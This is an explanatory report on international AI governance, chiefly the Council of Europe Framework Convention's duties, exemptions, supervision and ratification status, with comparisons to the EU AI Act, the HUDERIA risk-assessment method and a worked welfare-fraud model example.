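# International treaties on AI safety and security: what they require of states and how companies shaped them

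## How international agreements bind states and reach companies

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), states and sometimes companies set out how they will deal with the technology's risks, which range from biased decisions about jobs and benefits to the misuse of highly capable models. Governments have produced declarations and codes in quick succession since 2022, when generative AI caught the public's attention, but very few create legal duties. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has documented more than 1,300 national and international AI policies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the vast majority are non-binding.

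The best-known exception is the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. The Council is an organisation of 46 European states that has worked to uphold human rights since 1949. It is separate from the European Union (EU).

### Binding and non-binding agreements

A treaty is a written agreement by which states or international organisations take on legal duties towards one another. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four conditions: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must have the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. Intention is the most important condition for AI agreements between governments. Governments have issued written declarations on AI in recent years, but did not intend them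 to be legally binding.

Readers have to check a text's clauses to tell whether it is a binding treaty, because the title does not settle this. Treaties may also be called conventions, charters, covenants or protocols. Drafters often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duty, but some declarations are treaties. The 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is binding, for example, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not.

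A non-binding agreement still carries political weight. Other governments can reward a state that keeps its promise or shame one that ignores it, but they cannot claim that ignoring it breaks the law. Occasionally, the provisions of a non-binding text become binding over time. The United Nations Treaty Collection's guide gives the example of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose provisions may have later gained binding force as customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept through long practice. The AI texts are far too recent to have become customary law.

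### From adopted text to legal duty

A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone. One of these, adoption, fixes the wording. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty by a resolution of one of its representative bodies. A specially convened conference adopts one by a two-thirds vote unless it chooses another rule.

States then sign the treaty. For most large treaties, signing shows that a state is willing to continue and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but the state does not yet owe the treaty's duties. Those depend on ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win its parliament's approval and pass the laws it will need. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal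 effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty must enter into force, which commonly requires a set number of states to have consented. It then binds its parties, the states that have ratified or acceded to it. This can take a long time. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies these rules, took more than ten years to enter into force, from its adoption in May 1969 to January 1980.

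The Framework Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 but is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and then a three-month waiting period, according to the announcement on the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but no ratification other than the EU's. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no new ratification for November. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not a member state. Until the treaty enters into force,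 its obligations do not bind any signatory, including the EU.

States can also attach statements when they sign or ratify a treaty. A reservation excludes or changes the legal effect of a clause for the state that makes it. It must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and some treaties forbid reservations altogether. A declaration normally only explains how a state understands a clause.

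The Framework Convention lets each state choose how to deal with private actors, meaning companies and other bodies that are not public authorities. Each state announces its choice by declaration. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". Both countries signed the same text but took on different tasks, so what a state has promised depends on its declaration as well as the treaty.

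### Framework conventions

A framework convention sets broad principles and duties and leaves the detail for later, whereas an ordinary convention tries to regulate its subject by itself. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes two steps: states first agree on loosely specified obligations, then fill them in through further treaties called protocols. The first treaty normally states an objective, lays down general commitments (such as to "take measures" or develop policies) and creates bodies to continue the work. These commitments are vague, but they bind the parties as soon as the treaty enters into force.

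In 1992, for example, states concluded the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which entered into force in March 1994. It set a common objective and created a conference of the parties, a standing meeting where members negotiate further steps. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 later set binding numerical limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. States that joined the convention did not have to join the protocol. The United States ratified the convention and signed the protocol but did not ratify it.

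That history shows that a framework convention lets states start before they agree on the hard questions and assures each party a place in later talks, but cannot make them agree when those questions come up. Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have proved ineffective. For AI, they prefer a hybrid that combines a broad treaty with specific duties on the points where states already converge.

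The Council of Europe uses the term a little differently. In its December 2020 feasibility study, *A legal framework for AI systems*, a committee of government representatives and observers considered updating existing treaties, writing a new convention or framework convention, and relying on non-binding texts. In the committee's usage, a convention imposes concrete obligations and can give rights to individuals and companies, whereas a framework convention sets out broad principles and lets each state decide how to carry them out. The missing detail comes mainly from national law, so states don't have to negotiate a protocol to supply it.

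The committee saw three advantages in the looser form: it would avoid detailed legal duties for AI that could be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. The concern about prematurity is reasonable because AI changes so fast. But it is a reason to write the details later, and a treaty that leaves them to national governments does not guarantee that anyone will write them.

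A flexible text leaves states wide discretion. One party might pass a strict statute and another might issue guidance to its ministries, and both could plausibly claim to have complied. Flexibility also does not ensure that states join. The committee's study recognised that governments may vote for a treaty, sign it and still never ratify it, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*. So far, the Council of Europe's treaty has signatories from Europe, Asia and the Americas, but only one ratification in two years.

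### Three versions of the risk-based approach

Most AI agreements take what their drafters call a risk-based approach, which imposes stricter duties as the likelihood and severity of harm increase. The phrase covers at least three quite different methods, so two governments can endorse it and mean different things.

One method is for legislators to sort the uses of AI into risk tiers in advance and attach duties to each tier, as the EU did in its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies directly. This makes duties predictable. If recruitment is on the high-risk list, a company selling software that screens job applicants can look up its duties before it writes any code. But legislators can only list uses they foresee, and the list may burden a harmless product while omitting a dangerous new one.

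The Framework Convention relies on case-by-case assessment instead of a list. Somebody has to examine each system in its setting and ask whom it affects, how bad the harm could be and how probable it is. The same screening software might need few safeguards if it only sorts applications by date, but many if it rejects applicants without human review. This approach handles unpredicted uses better than a list does, but it depends heavily on the assessor's competence and honesty, and two assessors may well disagree.

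The remaining method is to set risk thresholds for models, largely regardless of how they are used. A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, fixed in advance, at which further safeguards or a halt become necessary. This method suits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because one such model may serve millions of purposes and so doesn't fit under a single entry on a list of uses. A capability threshold might be the ability to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. Finding out whether a model has crossed it requires tests, which can be run only once the model exists.

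Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to check. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and the result by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

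6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer, or a regulator who knows the developer's plan, can estimate how much compute a model's training will use before it begins. The AI Act ranks uses of AI by risk and also sets a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, though. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to get the same abilities, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. This is a particular problem for treaties because amending one takes the consent of all its parties, unless it provides an easier procedure. A threshold written into the main text could be out of date long before the parties agree on a new one.

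### Why treaties bind states, and how they reach companies

Companies develop most frontier AI, but they ordinarily cannot become parties to treaties because they have no power to make them. The duties fall on states. A treaty can still change what companies do, because states carry out their duties through new or existing national laws, which companies must obey whether or not they support the treaty.

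For example, the EU declared under the Framework Convention that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act. The Act was already law when the EU ratified the treaty, so ratification itself requires little new from companies selling AI in Europe. In a country without such legislation, the treaty could require a lot of new law or very little, depending on how the government uses its discretion.

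The Framework Convention treats private actors working on behalf of public authorities as a special case, covering them in the same provision as the authorities themselves. If a public authority hires a company to run an AI system that decides who receives a benefit, the authority keeps its responsibility.

Companies can also sign their own commitments, often at a government's invitation. These need no ratification or parliamentary approval, and a company can make the same commitment for its operations everywhere. But only willing companies sign, and the commitments create no duty under international law. Legislation also binds unwilling companies, but only those within reach of a state that has passed it.

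### What observers may do

Companies may also take part in negotiating the treaties they cannot join, usually as observers, who can attend and comment but not vote. According to Hoxtell, member states formally made the decisions in the committee that prepared the Council of Europe's feasibility study, while observer states, companies, academics and campaign groups could speak, submit written proposals and join working groups. The committee that later negotiated the treaty had a similar structure.

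Observers can influence negotiations without a vote. The United States was an observer, and Hoxtell concludes from interviews that it and the European Commission, the EU's executive, dominated the negotiations. Other governments wanted a treaty that the United States would join, which gave them a reason to accommodate it. A company cannot sign a treaty, so as an observer it has to rely on its expertise or on persuading a government to take up its position.

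Companies are the direct addressees of only two of the main international AI texts from 2023 and 2024, and neither of those is binding.

| Agreement | Date | Legally binding? | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | No | Organisations developing advanced AI |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | States and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | No | States and the EU |
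| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | No | Companies that signed |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | March and July 2024 | No | Mainly UN member states |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Opened for signature September 2024 | Yes, for its parties once in force | States and the EU |
| UN Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | No | Mainly UN member states |

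## The Council of Europe convention: what it requires of states

Each state that joins the Framework Convention must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A separate clause gives states more choice about companies acting on their own behalf. Most of the treaty's duties begin with the requirement that each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures, so how much the treaty changes in a country depends heavily on what counts as a measure.

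### New laws and existing ones

The word "maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), measures can include statutes, administrative guidance, circulars, court rulings and industry agreements on self-regulation. A state with sound laws on discrimination and data protection might therefore comply without passing new ones. The report is good evidence of what the drafters meant, but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so another party could dispute this reading.

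The drafters thought it crucial that each state assess the risks of AI in a given setting before deciding whether its existing laws and other measures deal with them. Article 1 also requires states to grade their measures by the severity and probability of harm. For example, a state can demand more of software that screens asylum claims than of software that sorts a ministry's post.

The treaty applies to AI the human rights duties that each state already has under other treaties and its own law, and it creates no new human rights. The same article can therefore require different things of different states. Norway has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, under which people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Japan and the United States are not parties to that convention and would apply the human rights treaties they have joined and their own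 law.

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The drafters took the definition from the OECD's November 2023 text, partly so that different countries' rules would use the same terms. Inference separates AI from software that only follows rules written by people. The treaty therefore covers a model that has learned from old files which claims look fraudulent, but not a program that calculates a pension from a formula officials wrote. A state may add detail to the definition in its own law but may not narrow it. The duties apply throughout a system's life, from planning and data collection to retirement, with an exemption for research.

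### Human rights and democracy

The broadest duty, in Article 4, requires states to have measures to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with their human rights obligations. The explanatory report treats those obligations as duties of result, meaning that a state may choose its means but the outcome must conform. On this reading, if a welfare office used AI to select benefit claims for refusal and the system wrongly turned down many claimants from one ethnic minority, the government could hardly defend itself by showing that it had sent the office guidance on fairness.

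Article 5, on democracy, imposes a softer duty. States must have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts and the separation of powers. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Possible measures, according to the drafters, include cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and action against disinformation. Since the duty is to try, a state does not breach it merely because somebody floods an election with faked videos. The drafters also say the article leaves existing law on freedom of expression unchanged, including on political advertising.

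### The seven principles

The next group of articles sets out seven principles. The drafters kept them general so that states could apply them in many settings as the technology changed. Each state implements them in a way that suits its own legal system.

The vaguest requirement is respect for human dignity and individual autonomy, in Article 7. The drafters worried that AI could reduce people to data points or manipulate them. They prescribed no mechanism, so a state could cite its constitution, its rules on how officials treat the public or a ban on manipulative systems as evidence of compliance. It would be hard to prove a breach of this article alone.

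Under Article 8, which is more concrete, a state must have transparency and oversight requirements that fit the context and the risk, including for identifying AI-generated content. In the welfare office, this might mean keeping a record of where the training data came from and giving claimants a list of the factors that the system considers. The drafters accepted that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a particular output, and that disclosure can conflict with privacy, trade secrets or national security. Each state decides how to balance disclosure against these interests. It can also choose among many forms of oversight, including audits, certification and sector regulators, and the drafters suggest protecting whistleblowers as one option.

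Article 9, on accountability, requires states to ensure that someone can be held responsible for harm. A state needs rules that let people trace a harmful decision to a specific person or organisation, such as civil or criminal liability or a procedure for contesting official decisions. If a welfare office blames its software supplier and the supplier blames the office's data, national law must provide a way to decide who is responsible. The treaty lets each state choose how to do this, for example whether to require proof of fault or make the supplier liable without it.

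The first part of the equality article requires states to have measures that uphold equality, including gender equality, and the existing ban on discrimination. The drafters list several sources of bias for states to consider, including developers' own prejudices, unrepresentative training data and officials who trust a machine's output too readily. Under the second part, states undertake measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", which goes further than treating like cases alike. This part applies only in line with a state's existing human rights obligations, wording the drafters chose to accommodate different legal traditions.

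Article 11, on privacy, probably adds the least for the countries that negotiated the treaty. It requires states to protect personal data and provide effective safeguards, but most of these countries already have data protection or privacy laws, often with a specialised authority to supervise compliance. The drafters did not intend the article to require any particular regulatory measure.

Reliability comes closest of the seven principles to AI safety in the technical sense. The explanatory report mentions robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the drafters want developers to treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's life. The legal duty in Article 12 is much weaker. Each party takes measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. A government that supported work on technical standards and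 did little else could reasonably argue that it had complied.

Article 13, on safe innovation, hardly creates a duty. Each party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," controlled environments where developers can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Regulators often call these sandboxes, and a state that sets up none does not violate the article. The drafters reasoned that developers can deal with some risks only at the design stage, and that supervised testing would let regulators see problems early.

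### What people affected by AI can demand

The articles on remedies are more specific than the principles. States must ensure that relevant information about any AI system that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to the bodies entitled to see it. Affected people should also get this information "where appropriate and applicable". It must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. For example, someone refused a welfare benefit should be able to learn enough about the system's part in the refusal to contest it.

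The explanatory report lets each state decide which effects are "significant" and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. If an official glances at the system's score and then signs a refusal, one government might find that the system substantially informed the decision, and another that the official made it alone. States must also provide remedies only to the extent that their international obligations already require them.

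Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. The drafters' main example is human review, before or after the decision. They add that reviewers should, where appropriate, have the necessary training and authority, and that the system should have built-in limits it cannot override. The point about built-in limits is unusually close to current concerns about keeping advanced AI under human control, but it appears only in the explanatory report and so is not binding.

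States must also "seek to ensure" that people are told, where appropriate to the context, when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. The drafters thought a chatbot on a government website would probably need such a notice. They did not mean to require one where the use of AI is obvious, or where telling people would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some police work.

Beyond these guarantees, Article 16 requires states to have measures for assessing and reducing risk. States also have lighter duties to take due account of the needs of children and people with disabilities, encourage digital skills, and seek to ensure, as appropriate, that the public can discuss important questions about AI. The treaty sets a minimum, so governments may go further, but they cannot use it to cut back existing rights.

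### What the treaty leaves out

Article 3 limits all these duties in three fields, and the wording differs for each.

A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to. "Related to" is broad, and the treaty does not define national security interests, so each government makes the first judgement about its own activities. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity and covers private contractors as well as intelligence services. It applies "with the understanding that" the state acts consistently with international law, including human rights law, and respects its democratic institutions.

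The drafters tried to keep the national security exemption narrow. In their view, the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake. For example, the treaty applies when detectives use facial recognition to find a burglar, but a state does not have to apply the treaty when its security service uses the same software to follow a suspected spy.

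The security exemption is open to objection because governments justify some of the most intrusive uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, on security grounds. The drafters answer that other human rights treaties still cover security work, so a measure that interferes with rights must have a basis in law and, where those treaties so provide, be necessary and proportionate. That is a fair answer for European states, whose citizens can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but it is less reassuring elsewhere. In all states, the exemption removes the duties that the treaty itself adds, such as documenting a system and giving affected people enough information to challenge it. People under secret surveillance are especially unlikely to find out about it any other way.

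Under the research exemption, the treaty "shall not apply" to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a model on its own computers would normally be exempt, but one that tests an unfinished hiring tool on real applicants would not. Once a developer releases a system, the drafters expect its design and development to comply in principle too, so the exemption mainly postpones some duties. Parties must also exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about serious risks that emerge in research.

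The phrase "made available for use" leaves a gap for frontier AI. A company's staff may use a very capable model for months before the company sells access to it, and the treaty does not settle whether such internal use counts as making the model available. If internal use doesn't count, the main protection is the exception for risky testing. A government would have to read "testing or similar activities" broadly to apply that exception to a model doing everyday work inside the company.

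The defence exclusion is the most complete: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It has no conditions about human rights or democratic institutions. The drafters adapted the sentence from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps national defence outside the organisation's remit. They point out that other international law still covers military AI.

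Governments discuss military AI in other forums. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of principles that more than 50 states have endorsed. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had to work out elements of a possible agreement by consensus, and was due to report to that convention's review conference in November 2026. By late 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

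### Supervision without a court

Article 26 requires each party to establish or designate at least one body to oversee compliance at home. These bodies must work independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A data protection authority or an equality commission could do this. The drafters also accept oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies", if they keep enough distance from the people they supervise. A unit inside a digital ministry might qualify, even if the ministry also promotes AI.

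International supervision relies on states' own reports. Within two years of becoming a party, a state must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, on how it has dealt with AI in the public and private sectors. After that it reports "periodically". The Conference has no fixed meeting schedule either. The Council's secretary general convenes it when necessary, or at the request of a majority of parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the Council's main decision-making body.

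Article 23 gives the Conference more modest powers than the Council of Europe's website suggests when it describes the Conference as determining how far states are implementing the treaty. The parties consult, exchange information and may recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. These recommendations are not binding, although the drafters expect parties to take them into account in good faith. The Conference can also hold public hearings, which would give campaigners and companies a chance to challenge a government's account. No article lets it inspect a state, demand documents or impose a penalty.

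The treaty has no court of its own. If two parties disagree about it, Article 29 obliges them to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. One could raise the other's conduct at the Conference, or the two could agree on an arbitrator, but the treaty gives neither a right to bring a case without the other's consent. Individuals cannot complain to the Conference, but someone in a Council of Europe state could still take a human rights case involving AI to the European Court of Human Rights, which would apply the European Convention on Human Rights.

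The closest thing to a sanction is restricting a state's participation in the Conference. This can happen only after a member state has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's founding principles, or after the Committee of Ministers has cut relations on similar grounds with a state that was never a member. Poor implementation of the AI treaty would not be enough. A party can also leave at any time with a little over three months' notice.

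The Conference's rules of procedure will determine the format and process of the reports, and therefore partly how demanding supervision becomes. The parties must adopt those rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so a single government can block strict rules by continuing to object.

### Who has joined

Several websites have wrongly reported that enough states have ratified the treaty for it to enter into force. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to announce that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by Britain, France, Norway and others. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Britain and Norway only as signatories and does not list France. The EU's ratification is still the only one in the official registers.

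Ten of the 21 signatories signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Albania signed most recently, in June 2026. In a leaflet, the Council of Europe counts all the G7 countries among the signatories. This is right only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, because no EU member state has signed in its own name.

At least three of the four ratifications still needed for entry into force must come from Council of Europe member states. Fifteen of the current signatories are member states, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Member states that have not signed, such as France and Türkiye, could also sign and ratify. The fourth ratification could come from any signatory, such as Canada or Japan.

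The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month that follows a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 December 2026, for example, the wait would end on 15 March 2027 and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April. The EU's first report would then be due by the spring of 2029, almost five years after the treaty opened for signature. A state that ratifies later has the same wait before the treaty binds it.

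The United States is unlikely to supply one of the missing ratifications. It signed under President Biden and is still listed as a signatory, but the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin (GPPi, 2026) considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, although it still talks to allies about responding together to certain national security threats.

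The United States has also moved away from the Council of Europe itself. In September 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving the Council's anti-corruption group, where it had participated since 2000 (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*). Only Russia and Belarus had left before. The withdrawal has no legal effect on the AI treaty, but it makes a request for the Senate's consent to ratification look even less likely.

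Other major AI powers could join only by invitation. GPPi points out that China, India and Russia are neither members of the Council of Europe nor observers there, and could not take part in the negotiations. Under Article 31, such states can accede only after the treaty has entered into force. The Committee of Ministers must also invite them with the unanimous consent of the existing parties, so any one party could keep China out.

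## Risk assessment under the Council of Europe convention

Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It prescribes a process but leaves most decisions within it to each state.

### Article 16 step by step

Risk assessment begins before anyone uses the system. The treaty requires that someone work out what could go wrong, judge how bad it would be, and act to prevent it or limit the damage, but it does not specify who. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state may write risk classes into its law or make the developers and users of AI assess their own systems. It may also require these assessments only for certain kinds of system, and ask for less paperwork from companies that would struggle to produce it.

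The assessment must consider the system's context and intended use, and the severity and probability of its possible effects. The drafters add that it matters how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. They also allow assessors to consider the expected benefits for society. This is sensible for a cancer-screening tool, since patients may also die if doctors don't use it. But a government could be tempted to weigh the savings from a welfare AI system against the harm to a few claimants. The state's existing human rights duties limit such trade-offs.

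Where appropriate and practicable, assessors should also consider the views of outside technical experts, civil society groups and people whose rights are at stake. They have to repeat the assessment throughout the system's life because the system and its surroundings both change. Documentation may include public reports of harm, and testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of the system, but the drafters mention both only as options.

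The wording of Article 16 varies a good deal in strength:

| Step | Key words | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | "adopt or maintain measures" | Have such measures |
| Weigh context, severity and probability | "take due account" | Consider these factors in its measures |
| Hear the people affected | "consider, where appropriate" | Consider their views when it thinks this appropriate |
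| Monitor, document and repeat | "include", "apply iteratively" | Build all three into its measures |
| Test systems before first use | "require, where appropriate" | Decide when to require tests |
| Deal with harmful effects | "seek to ensure" | Make a genuine effort |
| Ban or suspend a use | "assess the need" | Consider it |

Under Article 16, only the requirements to have risk-management measures and to include monitoring, documentation and repetition come close to duties of result. A state with no such measures would be in breach. However, the state owes only a working procedure, and harm can still occur under one. If a public authority's AI system discriminated despite a careful assessment, the state might comply with Article 16 and still breach its duty of result under Article 4.

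The clause on bans is especially loose. Each party must assess the need for a ban, a moratorium (a temporary halt) or "other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides which uses are incompatible, and even then it may choose a milder measure than a ban. The drafters wanted governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to check first whether some safeguard would be enough, and to review any ban so that they can lift it if the risk falls. The drafters also stress public consultation.

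The first public draft of the treaty, from June 2022, went further. It distinguished levels of risk and provided for full or partial bans on systems whose risks were unacceptable. The negotiators removed these levels early on. Their talks were confidential, so the reasons are not on record.

### HUDERIA, the Council's assessment method

States can use HUDERIA, a ready-made method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and more detailed materials for its first stage a year later.

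Using HUDERIA is voluntary. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as guidance without legal effect, and as neither an aid to interpreting the treaty nor a means of implementing it. The announcement of the first training course, the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), goes further, presenting HUDERIA as a way to put the treaty's principles into practice. Because the more cautious description comes from the method itself, a state that ignores HUDERIA does not breach the treaty by doing so.

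The method has four stages, and users may reorder them or leave some out. It normally opens with a context-based risk analysis, in which a team describes the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. The team then looks for risk factors (features of the design or setting that make harm more likely) and maps the rights the system could interfere with. Systems that pose little risk need no further work. At this stage the team also considers "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether an existing process would solve the problem as well and whether the available data is good enough.

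If the risks are significant, the team may consult the people affected, especially those who have little say over the design. Team members should also reflect on how their own backgrounds could lead them to overlook some harms. They then examine each possible harm in more detail and write a mitigation plan. The plan should preferably avoid the harm. If that is impossible, it should reduce the harm or, failing that, restore people to their earlier position, with compensation as a last resort. Regular reviews follow for as long as the system is in use.

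HUDERIA assesses the severity of a harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how fully those people can be restored to their earlier position). It treats probability as a separate variable. The method has no set formula for combining these four variables, so a team may use numbers, a risk matrix or verbal judgement.

The freedom to choose how ratings are combined can change the outcome. Suppose a team rates scale and scope from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. A harm that ruins the lives of a few people scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a trivial inconvenience to a whole country scores 1 × 4 = 4. The Council of Europe suggests that users consider both severe harms to a few people and minor harms to many, but lets them decide how to weight each. A team that wants approval for its product could choose the formula that produces the lowest score,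 unless a regulator has prescribed one.

The best-documented pilot took place in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, under the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Each participating company worked with a mentor who had legal expertise. The companies' products included a video analytics platform, a tool that fills out doctors' reports, and technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma. Leslie and Klymchuk report in *From Treaty to Practice* that participants asked for basic training in human rights, help checking compliance with the AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how severe a risk is for different groups. The last request suggests that the companies found it hard to judge severity from the method's general questions.

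Their account is favourable but not independent. Researchers at Leslie's university helped to develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. Their account gives no figures for the harms that companies found or the products they changed as a result.

In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox. A follow-up project is meant to produce simpler assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with evaluations. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* page calls this project the first large-scale national application of HUDERIA.

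Training has also expanded. About 90 people attended the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025. In November 2026, teams from 20 local and regional authorities attended another in Paris, according to the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities (2026), the Council of Europe's assembly for local government. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* page lists the organisers' aims, which included testing the method on a high-priority local use of AI and learning how to adapt it for local authorities. Finding out whether HUDERIA prevents harm would require comparing systems that went through it with similar ones that did not, which neither the pilot nor the courses were meant to do.

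### The AI Act's fixed categories

The EU's AI Act sets out much of the risk classification in the law itself. It prohibits a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring. It imposes detailed duties on the developers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide asylum claims, job applications or access to public benefits. It also imposes transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, so that users know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a separate category tied to the Act's compute threshold, must assess and reduce that risk.

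A system on the high-risk list can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which may be because it does not materially influence a decision. Such a system might only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, or prepare material for a human assessment. The exception does not cover listed systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

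The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The treaty and the EU AI Act are compatible. The treaty's drafters accept risk classes in national law as one way of carrying out Article 16, so the EU can rely on the Act's categories, though another party could comply without using risk classes.

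### A city's fraud model under both systems

Suppose a city receives 50,000 welfare claims a year, 500 of them fraudulent, and buys a model that flags possible fraud. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims, or 400, and 5% of the 49,500 honest ones, or 2,475. So only about 14% of its 2,875 flags are correct.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose 9,900 of the honest claims come from a district where many residents belong to an ethnic minority, and the model wrongly flags 12% of these but only 3.25% of the rest. It would then raise 1,188 false alarms in the district and 1,287 elsewhere. The district's residents would face almost half of the false alarms, though they submit only a fifth of the honest claims.

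The treaty treats the city as a public authority, so its government cannot choose the looser option available for private companies. It must have measures that cover the model's risks. If those measures included HUDERIA, the city's team would probably ask where the training data came from. Records of past investigations reflect where inspectors looked for fraud as well as where it occurred, so a model trained on them may send inspectors back to the same streets. The team would also have to ask whether simply comparing claims with payroll records would catch as many fraudulent claimants.

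The severity of a false alarm depends largely on how the city responds. If the city stops payments as soon as the model flags a claim, the scale is high, because a poor household may miss its rent. The scope is 2,475 claims a year. Reversibility is limited, since back pay does not undo an eviction. The probability of a false alarm is one in 20 for honest claims overall and about one in eight in the district.

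The simplest safeguard is to keep paying benefits until a caseworker has investigated, which greatly reduces the severity of the harm without changing the model. The city could also remove data that causes the disparity, record false alarms by district, and repeat the assessment whenever the benefit rules change.

But Article 16 sets no maximum rate of false alarms and does not require this method. Another government could plausibly claim to have complied by relying on its discrimination law, its ordinary audit rules and a circular telling cities to monitor their software and keep records. Whether the city could lawfully use the model would then depend mainly on human rights and discrimination law.

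The AI Act is more specific. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The model would probably count as high-risk because it profiles claimants, though the supplier might argue that a flag is only a preliminary step before a human investigation. Once the duties apply, the supplier will need a risk-management system, suitable training data, automatic logs and a design that allows human oversight. The city will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and assign competent staff to supervise the model.

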